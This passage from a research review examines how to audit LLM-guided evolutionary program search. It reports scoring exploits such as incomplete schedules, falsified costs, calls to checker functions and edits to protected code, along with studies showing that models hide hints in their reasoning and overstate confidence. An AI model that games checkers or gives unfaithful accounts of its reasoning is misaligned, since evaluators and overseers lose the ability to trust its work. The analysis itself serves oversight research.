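Pelleriti and colleagues took 36 events that they describe as new best scores and sent each stored prompt to a model ten more times. Nearly every replay produced a working program, though almost never the original one. The median replayed score was 0.76 of the original, and the researchers concluded that the score gain is broadly reproducible even though the program is not.

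The ratio doesn't establish this, because it compares whole scores rather than gains. Suppose a parent scores 0.90 and its child scores 1.00. A replay that scores 0.76 recovers 76% of the child's score but is worse than the parent. In one case the paper labels "parent-revert", the replays scored 0.96 of the original, so even returning to the parent's approach may lower the score very little. Subtracting the parent's score from both numbers before dividing would measure how much of a breakthrough is reproducible.

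We should also expect some shortfall, because a program that sets a record is often a lucky draw, and new draws from the same prompt will usually score lower. Results varied widely between prompts. Replays of one circle-packing prompt got nearly the same score each time, while only half of the replays of another passed the checker.

### Tuning a program from the middle of the run

A program can be written as *p* = *s*(θ), where *s* is its structure and θ is its list of constants. To separate the two, Pelleriti and colleagues took 36 programs from the middle of runs and changed only the constants. A language model chose up to eight constants and a range for each. Bayesian optimization, which uses earlier results to decide which values to try next, then tested 24 settings.

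Tuning improved 22 of the programs, left 8 unchanged and made 6 worse. Of the 15 tuned programs compared with the best program from the whole run, 13 matched or beat it. The largest gain came on a problem about placing points in a triangle so that no three form a very small triangle. The full run reached 0.521 in 100 rounds, and one of its intermediate programs reached 0.886 after tuning.

On these mathematical tasks, an ordinary optimizer could do much of the later search's work in 24 tests. The earlier rounds still mattered because they produced the structures that the optimizer tuned. A late rise in score is therefore weak evidence that the guidance model is still finding new algorithms.

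### Gains that fail on new tests

The contest problems have public tests, which guided the search, and private tests, which determine the official result. Pelleriti and colleagues rescored the programs on the private tests for 30 combinations of framework and problem.

| Framework | Problems compared | Private score rose | Private score fell | No change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenEvolve | 9 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
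| EvoX | 8 | 0 | 3 | 5 |
| GEPA | 7 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| ShinkaEvolve | 6 | 4 | 2 | 0 |

The losses ranged from 1 to 1,995 rating points. On one problem, OpenEvolve's program gained 1,606 points and ShinkaEvolve's lost 1,610, although both had improved on the public tests.

Picking the highest of many noisy scores is enough to cause such failures, even without a scoring exploit. *EvoRank* (Patel and Patel, 2026) used evolutionary search to improve the ranking of hotel search results. In the first experiment, the language model could change only the formula used to train the ranking system. Scores rose on the queries used for selection, but on about 60,000 new queries the best formula beat its starting point by only 0.0002 on a scale from 0 to 1. Random search with the same budget did at least as well.

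The selection scores had a margin of error of 0.007 to 0.009, while most components of the formulas changed the result by less than 0.005. If 50 equally good candidates had independent errors of this size, the top scorer would appear about 0.009 better than it was. A steadily rising best score can therefore come from selecting on noise, even if the model's edits improve nothing. In a second experiment, the same kind of search could change the whole ranking pipeline, where larger improvements were possible, and about 70% of the gain carried over to new queries.

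### Separating inherited code from feedback

Evolutionary search gives the model a partly improved program and information about what still fails. Yang and Shi (2026), in *Lineage Is Memory*, varied the two separately in 1,750 preregistered runs on nine tasks. Depending on the run, the model edited either the best candidate so far or the original "seed" in every round. The candidates were Python functions or prompts for another model, and the search allowed only 8 or 12 evaluations. The table gives average accuracy on new examples from the seven main tasks, with GPT-4.1 mini as the guidance model.

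| Feedback shown to the model | Starting from the seed | Editing the best so far |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.5% | not tested |
| First four failures | 63.3% | 94.6% |
| Four varied failures | 69.4% | 94.0% |
| Four random examples | 68.6% | 88.6% |
| Summary of all failures, with correct answers | 78.9% | 92.8% |

Editing the best candidate with four failures shown worked better than restarting with a summary of all of them. Yang and Shi tried a stronger guidance model, GPT-4.1, in five conditions and found no clear gain in any. Claude Haiku 5.5 also did better when it could build on earlier candidates, by an average of 22 percentage points on five tasks.

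The model's weights never change, so much of the apparent learning in such a trace is stored in the candidate's text. Inheritance also changes the feedback. Once a candidate solves some cases, others replace them on the list of failures, whereas a search that restarts from the seed keeps showing the same first four failures. The experiment doesn't fully separate this effect from the benefit of keeping the code. Yang and Shi also designed most of the tasks so that the seed lacked rules the model had to discover, which favours accumulation. On two public benchmarks, the advantage was only about 9 points.

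Seeing a narrow set of failures made the model write narrower programs. For a function that reads file sizes, Yang and Shi measured how often proposals handled kinds of input left out of the feedback. The rate was 43% when the model saw no feedback and 32% when it saw four failures of other kinds. For a function that reads durations, the rate fell from 5.8% to 0.3%. In the sorting search, an auditor reading rejected candidates might have counted such programs as evidence for guide T, whose only goal is to pass the visible examples.

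Adding a single sentence to the prompt can also change how a model seems to behave. On a task of sorting bank customers' queries into 12 categories, the first-four-failures method scored 37% when it built on earlier candidates. When Yang and Shi added an instruction to copy every fact revealed by the feedback into the candidate, accuracy rose to 86%, and the average number of category names in the final candidate rose from 5.6 to 11.7. On a translation task where the seed already listed all the options, the same instruction lowered accuracy by 6 points.

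### Changing the model

Replacing only the guidance model shows which features of a trace depend on the model. In *What Makes an LLM a Good Optimizer?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models, all from 2025 or earlier, the same starting candidates and selection rule on eight tasks. They also measured how well each model did without search.

This starting ability only partly predicted the final results. On a task to find a short route through 60 cities, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Mistral 7B started at about the same level. Gemini's routes kept improving and became more alike, while Mistral's stayed varied and improved little. Across models, the average novelty of the candidates did not predict final performance. The frequency of new best scores explained about twice as much of the variation in final performance as starting ability did, but this link is partly built in, because those improvements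 produce the final score.

These differences reflect tendencies of the models, since the surrounding code was the same. They may look larger than they are, because each model was editing its own earlier output after the first round, and a small difference could grow with every round. EvoReplay can avoid this by sending one stored prompt to two models and comparing their outputs.

### From habits to aims

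An ordinary trace usually contains only one response to each prompt. Resending the prompt lets an auditor estimate how likely the model is to write each kind of program. It can also partly make up for missing records. For example, an auditor could replay ShinkaEvolve's prompts with the novelty filter turned off and count how many proposals the filter would have refused. A small sample can still miss rare kinds of program.

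Even exact probabilities would not show what the model is aiming for, because the formula of Cao and colleagues would still be consistent with many different rewards. The experiments on EvoTrace also never varied what the checker rewards. An auditor could take a stored prompt, change its description of how the checker scores programs, and see whether the proposals change. But a change would not distinguish a model that aims for high scores from one that simply follows the prompt, since both should respond.

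## Scoring exploits in program archives: the model's aim or the selection rule's effect

A scoring exploit is a program that earns points without doing the task. Evolutionary search keeps editing its highest scorers, so one exploit can leave dozens of descendants in the archive. Before treating an archive full of exploits as evidence about the guidance model, an auditor has to work out whether the model repeatedly produced new ones or whether most descend from a single exploit that the selection rule kept choosing.

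Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) describe the clearest case of a scoring exploit in *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*. They analysed 600 logged runs, 40 for each of three search methods (OpenEvolve, EvoX and AdaEvolve) on each of five tasks. In each run, OpenAI's gpt-5-mini made 200 proposals. One task was to schedule 300 database transactions. Transactions that use the same data can delay each other, so a good order finishes sooner and gives a higher throughput. AdaEvolve's highest-scoring program placed only 3 of the 300 transactions, but the checker accepted the schedule. It scored 21,277, while the best valid programs scored about 4,400. In the worst run, the 69 highest-scoring distinct programs all used this exploit, as did more than a third of all candidates.

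### Equal costs and reruns

The study's main purpose was to compare evolution with a simpler method, asking the model for many independent programs. For each task, Oved and colleagues drew 8,000 programs using a prompt that contained only the task description. Researchers usually give the two methods the same number of programs, but an evolutionary proposal uses more tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes, because its prompt includes the parent program and part of the archive. Each proposal used about 16,000 to 39,000 tokens, and each independent sample used about 4,000 to 6,000. If both methods get the same number of tokens, sampling can therefore make roughly six times as many attempts.

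On transaction scheduling, AdaEvolve found the exploit early, so its best score was initially 5.06 times that of sampling whether Oved and colleagues matched proposals or tokens. They then reran stored programs and counted the transactions in each schedule. The audit went through each run in order and reran a candidate only if its recorded score beat the best valid score so far. This took about 6 reruns per run instead of 200, or roughly 720 instead of 24,000 for the task's 120 runs. Six is plausible because, if 200 scores came in random order, the expected number of new bests would be 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/200, or about 5.9. The audit leaves most candidates unchecked, so it can correct the winning score but can't measure how often the model wrote exploits.

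After the audit, AdaEvolve's advantage fell from 5.06 to 1.02 and OpenEvolve's from 1.14 to 1.02, excluding three runs whose top programs were all exploits. EvoX's stayed at 1.04 because all 40 of its winners placed every transaction. Across the five tasks, evolution was at most 5% ahead of sampling in 12 of the 15 combinations of task and method. It was 23–28% ahead in the other three, all on the triangle problem that also appears in EvoTrace. These margins may understate the value of evolution, which was still improving when the budget ran out. With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the guidance model, the average margin on the three computer-systems tasks was 30%.

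### A false price that survives a rerun

Re-execution alone missed an exploit on another task, Cloudcast, where a program plans how to send data across cloud networks at the lowest cost. The checker computes the price from the network data in the candidate's plan, not from the network the program was originally given. A plan can therefore pass the check that all data are delivered while being priced at a fraction of its true cost, and rerunning the program reproduces the false price. Oved and colleagues caught the exploit only by comparing the plan's network with the original. One such program was EvoX's overall winner on Cloudcast, and removing it cut EvoX's advantage over sampling from 1.08 to 1.05.

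The table counts runs whose winning program failed the audit.

| Task | What the winning program did | Runs affected |
|---|---|---|
| Transaction scheduling | Placed 3 of 300 transactions | 3 of 120 |
| Cloudcast | Sent no data | 2 of 113 |
| Cloudcast | Misreported the price | 2 of 113 |
| PRISM (language-model serving) | Served 2% of requests | 22 of 120 |
| Circle packing | No exploit found | 0 of 120 |
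| Triangle problem | No exploit found | 0 of 120 |

Only the PRISM exploit was visible in the logs, which record how many requests each program served. On the two geometry tasks, the checker validates each program's output itself.

### How one accident fills an archive

Suppose a guidance model writes an exploit by accident once in 200 proposals. The chance of at least one exploit in a run of 200 proposals is 1 − 0.995²⁰⁰, or 63%. Suppose the first one appears at proposal 100, the selection rule then always picks the highest scorer as the parent, and 90% of children keep the exploit. The second half of the run will contain about 90 exploits, roughly 45% of the whole run, although the model produces a new exploit only 0.5% of the time.

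The transaction exploit was apparently much rarer than 1 in 200 proposals. It scored about five times as much as any valid program, so it would win any run in which it appeared. At a rate of 1 in 200, it should have won about 76 of the 120 runs, but it won only 3. If every proposal before the first exploit was equally likely to contain it, the best-fitting rate is about 1 in 7,900 proposals.

At that rate, nearly all the exploits in the worst run must have come from the model editing or imitating earlier exploits in its prompt. When a model edits only part of a program, the child keeps the exploit unless the edit repairs it. Some edits may have done so, but the repaired programs would have scored about a fifth as much, so the selection rule would have favoured siblings that kept the exploit.

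An auditor who treats the copies as independent choices will greatly overstate the evidence. In the invented sorting search, each lookup table multiplied the odds by 5 in favour of guide T, which aims only to pass the visible examples. Counting 69 copies of one table separately would multiply the odds by 5⁶⁹, or about 10⁴⁸.

Keeping the best of many runs makes a false gain more likely. According to a companion paper, *Evolution or Illusion?* (2026), researchers usually test a method with one run and sometimes up to three. If 2.5% of runs contain the transaction exploit, the best of three runs has a 7% chance of showing a false fivefold gain, and the best of 40 has a 64% chance.

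### Tests that separate the explanations

The two explanations predict different results in four tests.

| Test | Rare accident spread by selection | Model that tends to write exploits |
|---|---|---|
| Independent samples, with no archive in the prompt | Exploits are rare | Exploits are common |
| Evolutionary proposals before any exploit enters the prompt | Exploits are rare | Exploits are common |
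| First appearance | In a few runs, at scattered times | In many runs, often early and in unrelated lineages |
| The same prompts with the broken rule stated | New exploits mostly stop | Exploits continue, perhaps in new forms |

The second test is needed because the model generates independent samples without feedback. It might start writing exploits only after it sees scores, or after it submits candidates to learn how the checker works.

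Oved and colleagues don't report an exploit rate for their independent samples, but the samples behind the ratio of 5.06 probably didn't include the exploit. If the best sample had also placed only three transactions, the ratio would have been close to 1. This is weak evidence about the model, because at a rate of 1 in 7,900 there is a 36% chance of finding no exploits in 8,000 samples. Only 3 of 120 runs produced a winner with the exploit, which seems to favour the accident explanation. The audit of Gemini 2.5 Flash found no exploits among 118 winners, but there are too few cases to establish a difference between the models.

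For the last test, an auditor could take prompts from before the first exploit, add the requirement that every schedule include all 300 transactions, and send both versions to the model. If the exploit is rare, this test takes many replies. At one exploit per 7,900 replies, the auditor would need about 24,000 replies to the original prompts to expect three exploits.

As in the sorting search, even a high rate of exploits would show only a tendency. But if the model kept writing exploits after reading a clear rule against them, misunderstanding the task would be a less likely explanation.

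### Deleted steps and deliberate-looking code

The code of an exploit also contains evidence about its origin. Poudel, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution*, used OpenEvolve to write rules for shrinking a language model's cache, the stored data about earlier text that the model uses as it writes. In the final tests, the rules had to discard 88% of the cache. The winning programs from two runs discarded nothing, so they scored 95.6, almost the same as the full cache's 95.7. The original code sorted the entries so that the best *k* came last, then kept only those *k*. The guidance model had deleted the second step. After the researchers restored it, the two programs scored 68.2 and 27.0.

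The same deletion produced the winning program in another run of 1,500 iterations, this time in code that the model was not supposed to edit. At iteration 1073, the search had a valid program that scored about 90.7. By iteration 1264, a program that kept the whole cache and scored 95.6 had replaced it. Markers in the file showed which section was open to editing, but OpenEvolve did not enforce them and its default prompt did not mention them. The violation is therefore weak evidence about whether the model would follow a rule it had read. The deletion is also an easy mistake to make, and making it once in more than a thousand iterations was enough to produce the winning program. Its appearance in three runs suggests that this model was prone to it in this code.

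An exploit in *Initialization Improves LLM-Driven Discovery* (2026) is harder to explain as a slip, because it takes several steps that make sense only together. On Cloudcast, Gemini 3.5 Flash wrote a program that looked for the checker's functions while running and tried to use them to choose among possible answers. The researchers found such programs by reading the code. They removed every result above 0.015, since valid programs rarely scored above 0.01, but this filter would miss exploits with lower scores.

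People who use AlphaEvolve also report elaborate exploits. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* covers more than 2,300 experiments by 11 mathematicians over three months. In one experiment, a candidate defined its own list type and changed what "length" meant for it. Before each search began, a separate AI agent scanned the experiment's setup for known weaknesses, but exploits still commonly emerged. The study doesn't give the share of candidates that were exploits, so it can't show how often the model invented exploits and how often it inherited them.

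### Limits on editing

*Let the Barbarians In* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found that exploits were more frequent and more subtle when the model could rewrite the whole file than when it could make only limited edits. The paper gives no rates, but it describes two cases from full rewrites. On a task about placing models on graphics processors, one program deleted the variable that set the memory limit, caught the resulting error and continued without a limit. On Cloudcast, another program left out some of the data and cut the apparent cost by 90%.

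Limiting which code the model can edit can block such exploits without changing the model's tendency to attempt them. To measure that tendency, an auditor would have to log the edits that the system refuses. The system must also enforce the limits. Cheng and colleagues treat code outside the editable section as protected when edits are limited, but Poudel and colleagues found that OpenEvolve let edits to such code through.

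### Inspection by a second agent

Inspecting candidates before selection is close to the second test in the table. In Vesper, the system from *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents*, an inspecting agent keeps flagged candidates from becoming parents, so the flag rate mostly reflects what the guidance model writes from parents that passed inspection.

On circle packing, the inspector flagged 7.8% of programs by gpt-5.2-codex, OpenAI's larger coding model in the comparison, and 16.6% when the model could also query a database of past attempts. Each figure comes from two runs, so the difference may be due to chance. At a rate of 7.8%, a run of 200 proposals is almost certain to contain an exploit. With inspection off, the highest recorded scores exceeded 10¹⁰, although the best valid score was about 2.636. These results are a much stronger sign of a tendency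 in the model than the three transaction runs.

The inspector flagged none of about 376 programs written by a smaller model, gpt-5.1-codex-mini, which suggests that false alarms are rare, at least on that model's code. The inspector used the same model, so it might have missed exploits that the model wrote. But without inspection, the smaller model's best scores were also about 2.636, so that model probably found no exploit with an extreme score.

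The paper reports no error rate for the inspector, and an exploit it misses can still become a parent. An auditor could estimate the miss rate by planting known exploits among the candidates. Simple rules applied after a search can also work. When the researchers discarded every score above 3 from the gpt-5.2-codex runs without inspection, the best remaining score matched the best score in the better of the two inspected conditions.

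*Frontis-MA1* (2026) describes an inspector that reads programs before they run. Its purpose is to catch exploits during training, such as submitting a shuffled sample answer file. Those exploits were most noticeable in smaller models, the opposite of the pattern in Vesper.

### Different models and selection rules

Weaker models also did worse in *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026), which gave coding agents 30 large programming tasks with visible tests for individual features and hidden tests that combined them. The agents passed nearly all the visible tests, but weaker models failed more of the hidden ones. The paper treats the whole gap between the two pass rates as gaming. Some of the gap comes from deliberate-looking shortcuts, such as a 2,900-line "compiler" that memorized the test inputs, but some could come from honest attempts whose parts don't work together. A weaker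 model could therefore have a larger gap without writing more exploits.

The comparison of search strategies is useful because it changes the selection rule while keeping the coding agent the same. Claude Code had a gap of about 43 to 48 percentage points with all three strategies. One strategy repeatedly revises a single program and returns the last version, whatever its score, so selection by score can't explain the gap there. The gap was largest for Codex when the search always kept the program with the best visible score, and for OpenCode when the search explored several branches. The effect of selection depends on the agent, so an auditor has to measure it for each system.

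### Finding gaps in the checker

Selection makes exploit counts unreliable, but it also makes evolutionary search good at exposing faults in a checker. An exploit that occurs once in 7,900 proposals would be easy to miss in a random sample of programs, but in a search it rises to the top of the archive. An auditor can then read its code to see which requirement the checker failed to enforce, regardless of why the model wrote it.

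Cheng and colleagues wanted programs that spread the load of a language model's "experts", its specialized components, across processors. One exploit achieved a good balance by assigning no weight to 97% of the experts, so they changed the checker to require at least one copy of each. Poudel and colleagues added a check that each policy keeps exactly the permitted number of entries, and they class violations as invalid rather than giving them a low score. For transaction scheduling, Oved and colleagues recommend storing a coverage number with every candidate. An auditor could then skip the reruns and count exploits throughout the archive, including those that never had the top score.

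A trace can also expose a fault in the scoring formula even when no program has bypassed the task. In *Auditing LLM Program Search for Bermudan Stopping with Primal–Dual Certificates*, Qian (2026) examined 24 attempts to write rules for when to exercise a financial option, along with a follow-up experiment. One program in the follow-up improved the selection score from 0.201146 to 0.200843, where lower is better, even though its estimated payoff fell slightly. The score improved only because its penalty for statistical uncertainty shrank. On new contracts, the program did worse than the one it had modified. A direct comparison of the two payoffs would not have selected it.

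## Stated reasons for proposals, and the tests made of chains of thought

Counting exploits shows at most what a guidance model tends to write. Language models often also write prose about their proposals, such as a plan, a summary of an edit, or a predicted score, and a trace may keep this prose beside the code. If the prose were faithful, it could show why the model wrote the code.

Most tests of stated reasons examine the chain of thought, the step-by-step reasoning that a language model writes before its answer. To test its faithfulness, researchers usually either plant a hint in the prompt and check whether a model that follows the hint mentions it, or alter the reasoning and check whether the answer changes.

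### Planting a hint

The hint test goes back to *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), in which Turpin and colleagues put biased examples into prompts. According to the summary in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023), the model's answers followed the bias, but its reasoning gave a different explanation and did not mention the biased examples.

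*Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (Chua and Evans, 2025) gives an example in which a model is asked which culture, once known as the temple-mound builders, lived mainly on maize and squash. Without a hint, the model picks the correct answer, Mississippian. When the prompt adds that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is Hohokam, the model switches to Hohokam. In one response, it writes that Mississippian seems to fit best but that it should respect the professor's choice. In another, unfaithful response, it doesn't mention the professor and supports its answer with an invented fact, that the Hohokam were associated with temple mounds.

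A second language model judged each response in which the hint had changed the answer. A response passed only if its reasoning described the hint's effect, and repeating the hint wasn't enough. DeepSeek-R1, which DeepSeek trained to reason at length, passed 59% of the time on the professor hint, compared with 7% for the company's corresponding model without that training. But when a user objected to an answer and asked "Are you sure?", every model that changed its answer almost never gave the objection as the reason.

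Chen and colleagues at Anthropic ran the best-known version of the test in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They added six types of hint to multiple-choice questions, including an expert's supposed opinion, an answer key in the question's metadata and an answer obtained through unauthorized access. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that had influenced it 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Responses that concealed a hint tended to contain more reasoning than those that acknowledged one. In another part of the study by Chen and colleagues, models learned through reinforcement learning to exploit hints for reward, but mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

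Young repeated the test on 12 models with publicly available weights, using 498 questions. In 10,276 runs, the model switched to the wrong answer that a text hint suggested. The models acknowledged the hint in an average of 69.7% of these runs, ranging from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. DeepSeek-R1 did so in 74.8%, nearly double its rate in the Anthropic study. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, a broader definition of acknowledgement and possible updates to the model, so rates from different studies aren't directly comparable.

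Even within one study, the acknowledgement rate depends on how responses are judged. Young's main judge, Claude Sonnet 4, assessed whether the reasoning depended on the hint. A second method accepted any response that matched certain keywords and sent the rest to a panel of three models. For hints that cited a professor, the acknowledgement rate was 53.9% by the main judge and 97.3% by the second method. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first by the second method but seventh by the main judge. Models evidently often mention the professor without describing any influence.

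Chance also affects the results. Young counts a model as influenced if its answer changes to the suggested one, but Chua and Evans found that models switch answers 1–5% of the time without a meaningful cue. One of Young's hints only moved the suggested answer to position A. It produced 186 switches in 5,976 runs (3%), which could be mostly chance. A hint about the model's own supposed earlier answer produced 650 switches and had the lowest acknowledgement rate, 35.5%. If 186 of those switches were also chance, the models had no influence to acknowledge in those cases, and the rate for the other 464 would be about 50%.

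The most useful result for trace design is that models mentioned the hint far more often in their reasoning than in their final answers. A keyword search found a mention in about 87.5% of chains of thought but only 28.6% of final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. Young interprets the gap as suppression, but it may also arise because final answers are shorter and the prompt asked only for a choice of option. Whatever the cause, an archive that keeps a model's closing summary and discards its reasoning loses most of these mentions.

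### Altering the reasoning

A model can mention a factor that made no difference, so researchers also test whether the written reasoning affects the answer. Lanham and colleagues cut chains of thought short after each sentence and asked a 175-billion-parameter model to answer from what remained. In a separate experiment, they inserted a mistake into one sentence and let the model continue from there.

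One question states that 30% of a population own a television and that 24% of those owners have at least four. The model originally multiplied the two figures and correctly answered 7.2%. When the researchers changed 24% to 20% in the reasoning, the model calculated 6%, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67%. In this case, the answer depended on the written steps.

For each task, the researchers plot how often the altered reasoning leads to the original answer against the share of the reasoning left intact. They summarize the task by the area above the curve, which is between 0 and 1. An area of zero means the alteration never changes the answer. The table shows four of their eight tasks.

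| Task | Area, reasoning cut short | Area, mistake added | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra word problems (AQuA) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28% | 43% |
| Logic questions (LogiQA) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42% | 43% |
| Text completion (HellaSwag) | 0.12 | 0.23 | 71% | 66% |
| Easy school science (ARC Easy) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96% | 96% |

On the easy science questions, the model could answer without reasoning, and the reasoning it wrote hardly affected its answers. Lanham and colleagues call such reasoning post-hoc, meaning that the model produces it after the conclusion is settled. Post-hoc reasoning can still be accurate, but there is less reason to trust it. On the logic questions, the reasoning often changed the answer but barely improved accuracy, so reasoning that affects the answer is not necessarily useful.

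Two other experiments tested whether the text helped the model in hidden ways. Replacing the reasoning with rows of dots didn't improve accuracy over giving no reasoning, so the model was not simply benefiting from extra computation. Rewording the reasoning barely changed accuracy, so the model probably hadn't encoded information in its choice of words.

On seven of the eight tasks, reasoning changed the answers of a 13-billion-parameter model more often than those of a 175-billion-parameter model. On addition problems, reasoning affected the answer less when the model was larger or the sums were easier. A guidance model might therefore rely on its stated reasoning when it designs a new algorithm but not when it makes a routine edit, such as changing a constant, so an auditor would have to test each kind of edit separately. Lanham and colleagues also caution that they could not independently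 observe the model's internal process, so their tests can rule out particular failures but cannot prove that a chain of thought is faithful.

### Reasoning text in newer models

Recent work mainly studies monitorability, which is whether someone who reads a model's reasoning can detect dangerous behaviour. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) measures two conditions for it, namely whether a person can follow the text and whether the text contains all the reasoning the model needed. It treats faithfulness as a separate property. A chain of thought could omit many influences on the answer and still reveal a plan to cheat, or it could be readable and complete but misdescribe how the model reached its answer.

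OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) tracks how much a model can do without writing out its reasoning and how well it can control the reasoning it writes, using both as proxies for monitorability. Models that predict text better before any further training can do more without written reasoning, and some architectural changes also increase this ability. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can increase control. The researchers call both measures imperfect but conclude that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor through their reasoning.

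These results qualify a more reassuring finding that OpenAI made in March 2026, that models were surprisingly poor at controlling their chains of thought and became worse at it with further training after the initial stage. OpenAI's system card for its Astra model, quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, reports that Astra's reasoning contains less incriminating information about its misbehaviour than that of earlier models. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) draws on tests at the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, and similarly concludes that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than the institute expected.

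The trend matters for search traces because it weakens the link that Lanham and colleagues found on difficult tasks. If a guidance model can design an algorithm without written steps, its notes need not be accurate or influence its code.

### A word search that grades every proposal

In guided search, unlike question answering, a model makes hundreds of proposals, and later prompts may include its earlier notes. Pan, Zhou and Hu (2026) tested stated reasons and predictions in this setting in *Self-Reports Are Not Verification*. They used Contexto, an online game that hides a word and ranks each guess by how similarly it and the hidden word are used. The hidden word has rank 1, and the largest rank in the study was 79,552. Every valid guess gets an exact rank, so the researchers could grade predictions about failed proposals as well as successful ones.

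Each run began with 15 candidates, each a category with three words. In each of up to 50 rounds, the language model wrote a changed version of each of the five best candidates and combined the top two into another. Ordinary code then kept the best five from the whole archive. Along with its words, the model had to list the earlier words it had relied on, give a reason in one or two sentences, predict a range of ranks, and estimate the probability that its best word would rank in the top 100.

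Qwen-3 14B, Gemma-4 12B and Ministral-3 14B each guided 50 runs on ten hidden words. In another 25 runs, Qwen made one guess at a time without evolution, and 25 more runs used Qwen with evolution but no reports. The 200 runs produced 12,249 reports, of which 11,976 came with a word that the game could grade. In 25 matched pairs of runs, asking for reports had no detectable effect on the number of guesses, and Qwen found every hidden word with and without them.

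### Calibration and ranking ability

In one run, where the hidden word was "fever", the model gave its proposal an 80% chance of reaching the top 100, but its best word ranked 5,053rd. To see whether such errors are typical, the study distinguishes two properties of stated confidence. Confidence is calibrated if proposals given a 30% chance, say, succeed about 30% of the time. It discriminates if the model gives higher probabilities to better proposals.

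A model can be well calibrated without ranking its proposals well, or the reverse. Suppose 10% of a model's proposals succeed. If it gives each one a 10% chance of success, it is perfectly calibrated, but its estimates don't distinguish good proposals from bad ones. Another model might give a 90% chance to proposals that succeed 20% of the time and an 80% chance to those that succeed 5% of the time. Its estimates are far too high, but they still rank the better group first.

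Pan and colleagues measure calibration with the expected calibration error. They sort reports into ten equal ranges of stated probability and compute

Σ (*n*ᵦ/*n*) · |average stated probability in range *b* − share of successes in range *b*|,

where *n*ᵦ is the number of reports in range *b* and *n* is the total. Zero is perfect. For discrimination, they use the correlation between the order of the stated probabilities and the order of the returned ranks. Low ranks are good, so a more negative correlation is better. The last two columns of the table are medians across runs.

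| Guidance model | Average stated chance of top 100 | Actual rate | Overstatement | Calibration error | Correlation with rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 14B | 47.7% | 10.0% | 4.8 times | 0.363 | −0.230 |
| Gemma-4 12B | 75.3% | 12.3% | 6.1 times | 0.652 | −0.450 |
| Ministral-3 14B | 67.9% | 7.3% | 9.3 times | 0.594 | −0.211 |

Gemma was the best at ranking its proposals but the worst at estimating their chances of success. For a random pair of proposals from the same run, one successful and one not, it typically gave the successful one the higher probability about 72% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The figure was 66% for Qwen and 63% for Ministral. Without evolution, Qwen's figure was 51%, close to guessing.

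The overstatement factors are probably too high, because the prompt asked about the best of the three proposed words, but the researchers graded the first word that received a rank. If each word had an independent 10% chance of success, the best of three would succeed 27% of the time, and Qwen's overstatement would fall from 4.8 times to 1.8. The same correction gives 2.3 for Gemma and 3.3 for Ministral. Words from one category tend to succeed or fail together, so the true factors should lie between these figures and the published ones.

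The overconfidence is real, because it also appeared in the runs without evolution, where Qwen proposed a single word at a time and the mismatch couldn't arise. In those runs, Qwen's stated probability was too high in every range, and its calibration error over all reports was 0.421, so it overstated its chances by 42 percentage points on average.

An auditor can correct poor calibration if the trace contains enough graded reports. If a model's proposals at a stated 80% have succeeded 15% of the time, ordinary code can replace 80% with 15%. This correction can't help if the model's confidence doesn't track quality. Gemma's reports are therefore the most useful of the three for deciding which candidates to examine first, despite having the largest calibration error.

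### Reasons written after the proposal

In the Contexto search, the model wrote its reason after the words it proposed. A language model generates text in order, and each new piece depends only on the prompt and the text already written. The reason therefore cannot have caused those words, and changing it could not change them. It may still be accurate if the same internal process produced both.

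Systems differ in the order in which the model writes its reasons and its proposals. In AlphaEvolve-like systems, the model reasons before it edits the code, so the reasoning can affect the edit. Even in the Contexto search, the model wrote a category name and a description before choosing its words, and these could have guided the choice. A trace should therefore record the order in which the model wrote the fields.

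A reason written after its proposal can still affect the next one if the system puts it in a prompt. When the model changed a Contexto candidate, its prompt included the reason stored with the parent. Pan and colleagues replayed 754 such steps, keeping the rest of the prompt the same. They ran each step separately with the genuine reason, an unrelated reason, meaningless filler of the same length, and no reason.

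| The genuine reason compared with | Typical change in rank | 95% interval | Same first word |
|---|---|---|---|
| An unrelated reason | 73 worse | 5 better to 477 worse | 15.5% |
| Filler | None | 242 better to 138 worse | 16.3% |
| No reason | 50 worse | 0 to 279 worse | 15.1% |

None of the three comparisons showed a benefit from the genuine reason, and the intervals are consistent with a typical benefit of at most about 250 ranks. The importance of such a gain depends on the stage of the search, because 250 ranks is minor for a word in 3,600th place but large for one in 300th. Individual results were also noisy, and the two ranks differed by more than 250 in about three-quarters of the pairs, so the experiment could have missed a benefit that occurs in only a few steps.

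The shares of matching first words also need a baseline, because the model chose its words partly at random and two replays with the same genuine reason would often disagree too. If such replays agreed about 15% of the time, the reason had no visible effect on the choice of word. A much higher rate would be evidence of an effect.

The prompt may have limited the influence of the stored reasons in two ways. It included an instruction not to copy the parent's reason blindly, and it already contained the parent's category, its best word and that word's rank, so a reason that repeated this information added little. In a program search, a stored note might have more effect if it recorded something the code doesn't show, such as why an earlier approach failed.

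### Selection and accurate reports

Evolutionary search improves the accuracy of reports only if surviving candidates have more accurate reports than the others and their offspring inherit that accuracy. In breeding, the expected improvement is the product of these two effects, so it is zero if either is missing.

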